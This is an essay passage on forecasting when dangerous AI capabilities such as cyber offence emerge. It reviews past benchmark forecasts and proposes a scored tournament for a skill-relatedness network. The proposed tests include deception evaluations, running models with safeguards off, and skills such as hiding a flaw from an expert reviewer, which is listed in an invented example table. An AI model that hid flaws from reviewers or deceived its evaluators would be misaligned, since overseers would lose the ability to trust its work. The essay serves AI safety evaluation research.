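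A score of 1 on RE-Bench means a solution as good as a human expert's. Pimpale and colleagues assumed in their first two forecasts that people would work hard to get the best out of the models. They didn't assume this in their RE-Bench forecast, which may be one reason it was too low.

Every forecast in the table was closer to the result than a forecast of no change would have been. But both sets of forecasts were somewhat too high on coding and 16 to 20 points too low on hacking. Relying on a strong link between the two skills would have made the hacking forecasts worse, because a forecaster who learned that coding would come in below expectations would have lowered them further.

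One year's results on two benchmarks are weak evidence against the link, and they could have other explanations. Pimpale and colleagues note that people had put far less effort into getting good results on Cybench than on SWE-bench Verified, so Cybench had more room for quick gains. Some survey respondents expected developers to avoid publishing high hacking scores.

The forecasts of dates went wrong in a similar way. Pimpale and colleagues expected a score of 90% on SWE-bench Verified around March 2026. According to *Claude Mythos System Card Preview*, the score went from 80.8% for Claude Opus 4.6 in February to 93.9% for Mythos Preview in April, so the forecast was about a month early. For Cybench they expected 90% in December 2026, with a 95% interval starting in April. Opus 4.6 solved all 35 of the Cybench tasks that Anthropic runs in February, ten months ahead of the forecast. (Cybench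 has 40 tasks, so Opus 4.6 would have scored below 90% on the full set only by failing all the other five.)

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk ratings during 2025. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and all three ratings rose. The median forecaster also gave a 40% chance for persuasion, but that question can't be resolved because OpenAI dropped the category. These questions come closest to forecasts of dangerous skills passing a threshold, but three results are far too few to judge a method.

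### Why dangerous skills are harder to forecast

Tests of dangerous skills are few, and developers soon replace them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 reports results on Cybench and five kinds of capture-the-flag exercise. Eight months later, the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 instead reports results on five other cyber tests, including ExploitGym and ExploitBench. Nobody can calculate how scores on the two sets correlate unless some models have results on both. Detailed results are even scarcer. The Stanford AIMS Lab has task-by-task Cybench results for only eight models.

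There are also few independent models. The 84 in the BenchPress table come from 13 developers, and just five developers made 63 of them.

Scores on a dangerous skill may also stay near 0% until it emerges and approach 100% soon afterwards, so they vary enough to show links with other skills only for a short period. The best Cybench score, for example, rose from 35% in late 2024 to close to the maximum little more than a year later. A forecasting method can have a low average error and still miss a skill's emergence. If 20 models score 0% on a test and the next one scores 60%, a method that always predicts 0% has a median error of zero.

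Developers don't publish every result. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.5*, complains that Google's report on Gemini 3 Pro describes many tests without giving the results, and finds several such cases in Anthropic's report. If developers are more likely to withhold alarming scores, the published scores will make dangerous skills look rarer than they are.

Finally, a developer can deliberately limit a skill. SecurityWeek reports that Claude Opus 5 finds software flaws nearly as well as Mythos 5, Anthropic's strongest model for cybersecurity at the time, but is much worse at exploiting them. Anthropic attributes the gap to its decision not to train Opus 5 directly on offensive cyber tasks. A network that closely linked the two skills would have predicted that Opus 5 would do well at both.

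### A fair test of a relatedness network

A fair test would begin on a set date, when the organisers would publish every score that the forecasters may use and each forecaster would submit a finished method. Howe similarly fixed the forecasting rule before the new training runs.

The 2025 survey shows why forecasters should all answer on the same date. It was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 (Dean and Lifland, 2025, *AI 2025 Forecasts*), and OpenAI announced its o3 model midway through. Of the 413 ranked forecasters, 275 answered after the announcement (AI Futures Project, *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*). Ajeya Cotra answered before the announcement, about a week before the best FrontierMath score rose from 2% to 24%.

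The organisers would then name perhaps 40 skills that no model has yet shown. Each would need its own test, pass mark, number of attempts and computing budget. AISI could supply some of the cyber tests from its cyber ranges and its capture-the-flag exercises, which it already sorts by difficulty. The deception tests should instruct the model to deceive, so that they measure whether it can. An independent body should run all the tests, so that the results don't depend on what developers publish or on whether they drop a category, as OpenAI did with persuasion. The models' safeguards should be off during testing.

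A skill that no model passes has no links to other skills, so the network would need a lower pass mark, such as 10% success, or partial scores. If every partial score is zero, the forecaster could instead use ratings of what the task demands.

For each skill, the network would give the probability that at least one model passes within six months. Three simpler forecasts would do the same:

- A general-index forecast extends the index into the future and works out the score it implies on each test. Cotra did this for 2026, predicting that the Epoch Capabilities Index would rise from 154 to 169, which implies about 85% on the original FrontierMath problems.
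- A trend line extends the best scores on each test separately.
- A no-change forecast gives every skill a probability of zero.

A no-change forecast can be hard to beat. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) asked six AI models yes/no questions about coming scientific advances. None got more than 53% right, while always answering "no" would have got 57%. In trade, forecasts based on the product network also did worse than a simple baseline. Besides the no-change forecast, a second baseline could assign each skill the rate at which similar skills passed in earlier periods.

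The network should start from the general-index forecast and adjust it, so that any difference between the two comes from the links between skills.

### Scoring the forecasts

The Brier score works well for this. It is the average of (probability − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the model passes the test for a skill and 0 if it doesn't, so a lower score is better. Here is an invented example with three skills.

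| Skill | Passes? | Network | General index | Trend line | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking into a defended network | Yes | 60% | 40% | 20% | 0% |
| Hiding a flaw from an expert reviewer | No | 10% | 40% | 20% | 0% |
| Finishing a week-long software project | Yes | 70% | 50% | 60% | 0% |
| **Brier score** | | **0.09** | **0.26** | **0.28** | **0.67** |

For comparison, the survey's three forecasts of OpenAI's risk ratings score 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by answering 50% every time.

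Forecasts that two skills will emerge together need their own score. In the example, the network gives the first skill a 60% chance of passing and the third a 70% chance. If the two were independent, the chance of both passing would be 42%. A network that treats them as related should give a higher figure, perhaps 55%, which the organisers can score in the same way. They should also use the general index to forecast each pair, because faster general progress would make both skills more likely to pass.

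The organisers could first rehearse on past dates. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) does this for AI forecasters, with 287 questions on subjects from finance to weather, and can generate new sets for other dates. However, a forecaster may already know the answers to questions about the past. When the BenchPress researchers used GPT-5.5 to predict hidden scores, its median error was 3.5 points when given the names of the models and benchmarks, and 4.7 without them. Some of that difference may have come from memorised published results.

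### How many skills would have to pass

The number depends on how much better the network is. Suppose a quarter of the skills pass within six months and the general index gives every skill 25%. The network splits them into two equal groups, gives the groups different probabilities, and is right about both. For an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance level,

forecasts needed ≈ 31 × (average of q(1 − q)) / d²

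where q is the network's probability for a skill and d is its distance from the index's 25%.

| Network's probabilities for the two groups | Forecasts needed | Skills that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 35% and 15% | about 550 | about 140 |
| 45% and 5% | about 115 | about 30 |

These numbers assume that skills pass independently, which is probably too optimistic. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview describes a "striking leap" on many benchmarks, and one such release could take several related skills past their marks together. If related skills always passed in groups of three, the test would need up to three times as many.

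About ten of the 40 skills in each six-month round would pass. At that rate, 30 passes would take 18 months and 140 would take seven years, so a test limited to dangerous skills could detect only a large advantage soon enough to be useful. The organisers could get an answer sooner by running the same test on several hundred ordinary skills, for which far more scores exist, and then checking separately whether the result also holds for dangerous ones.
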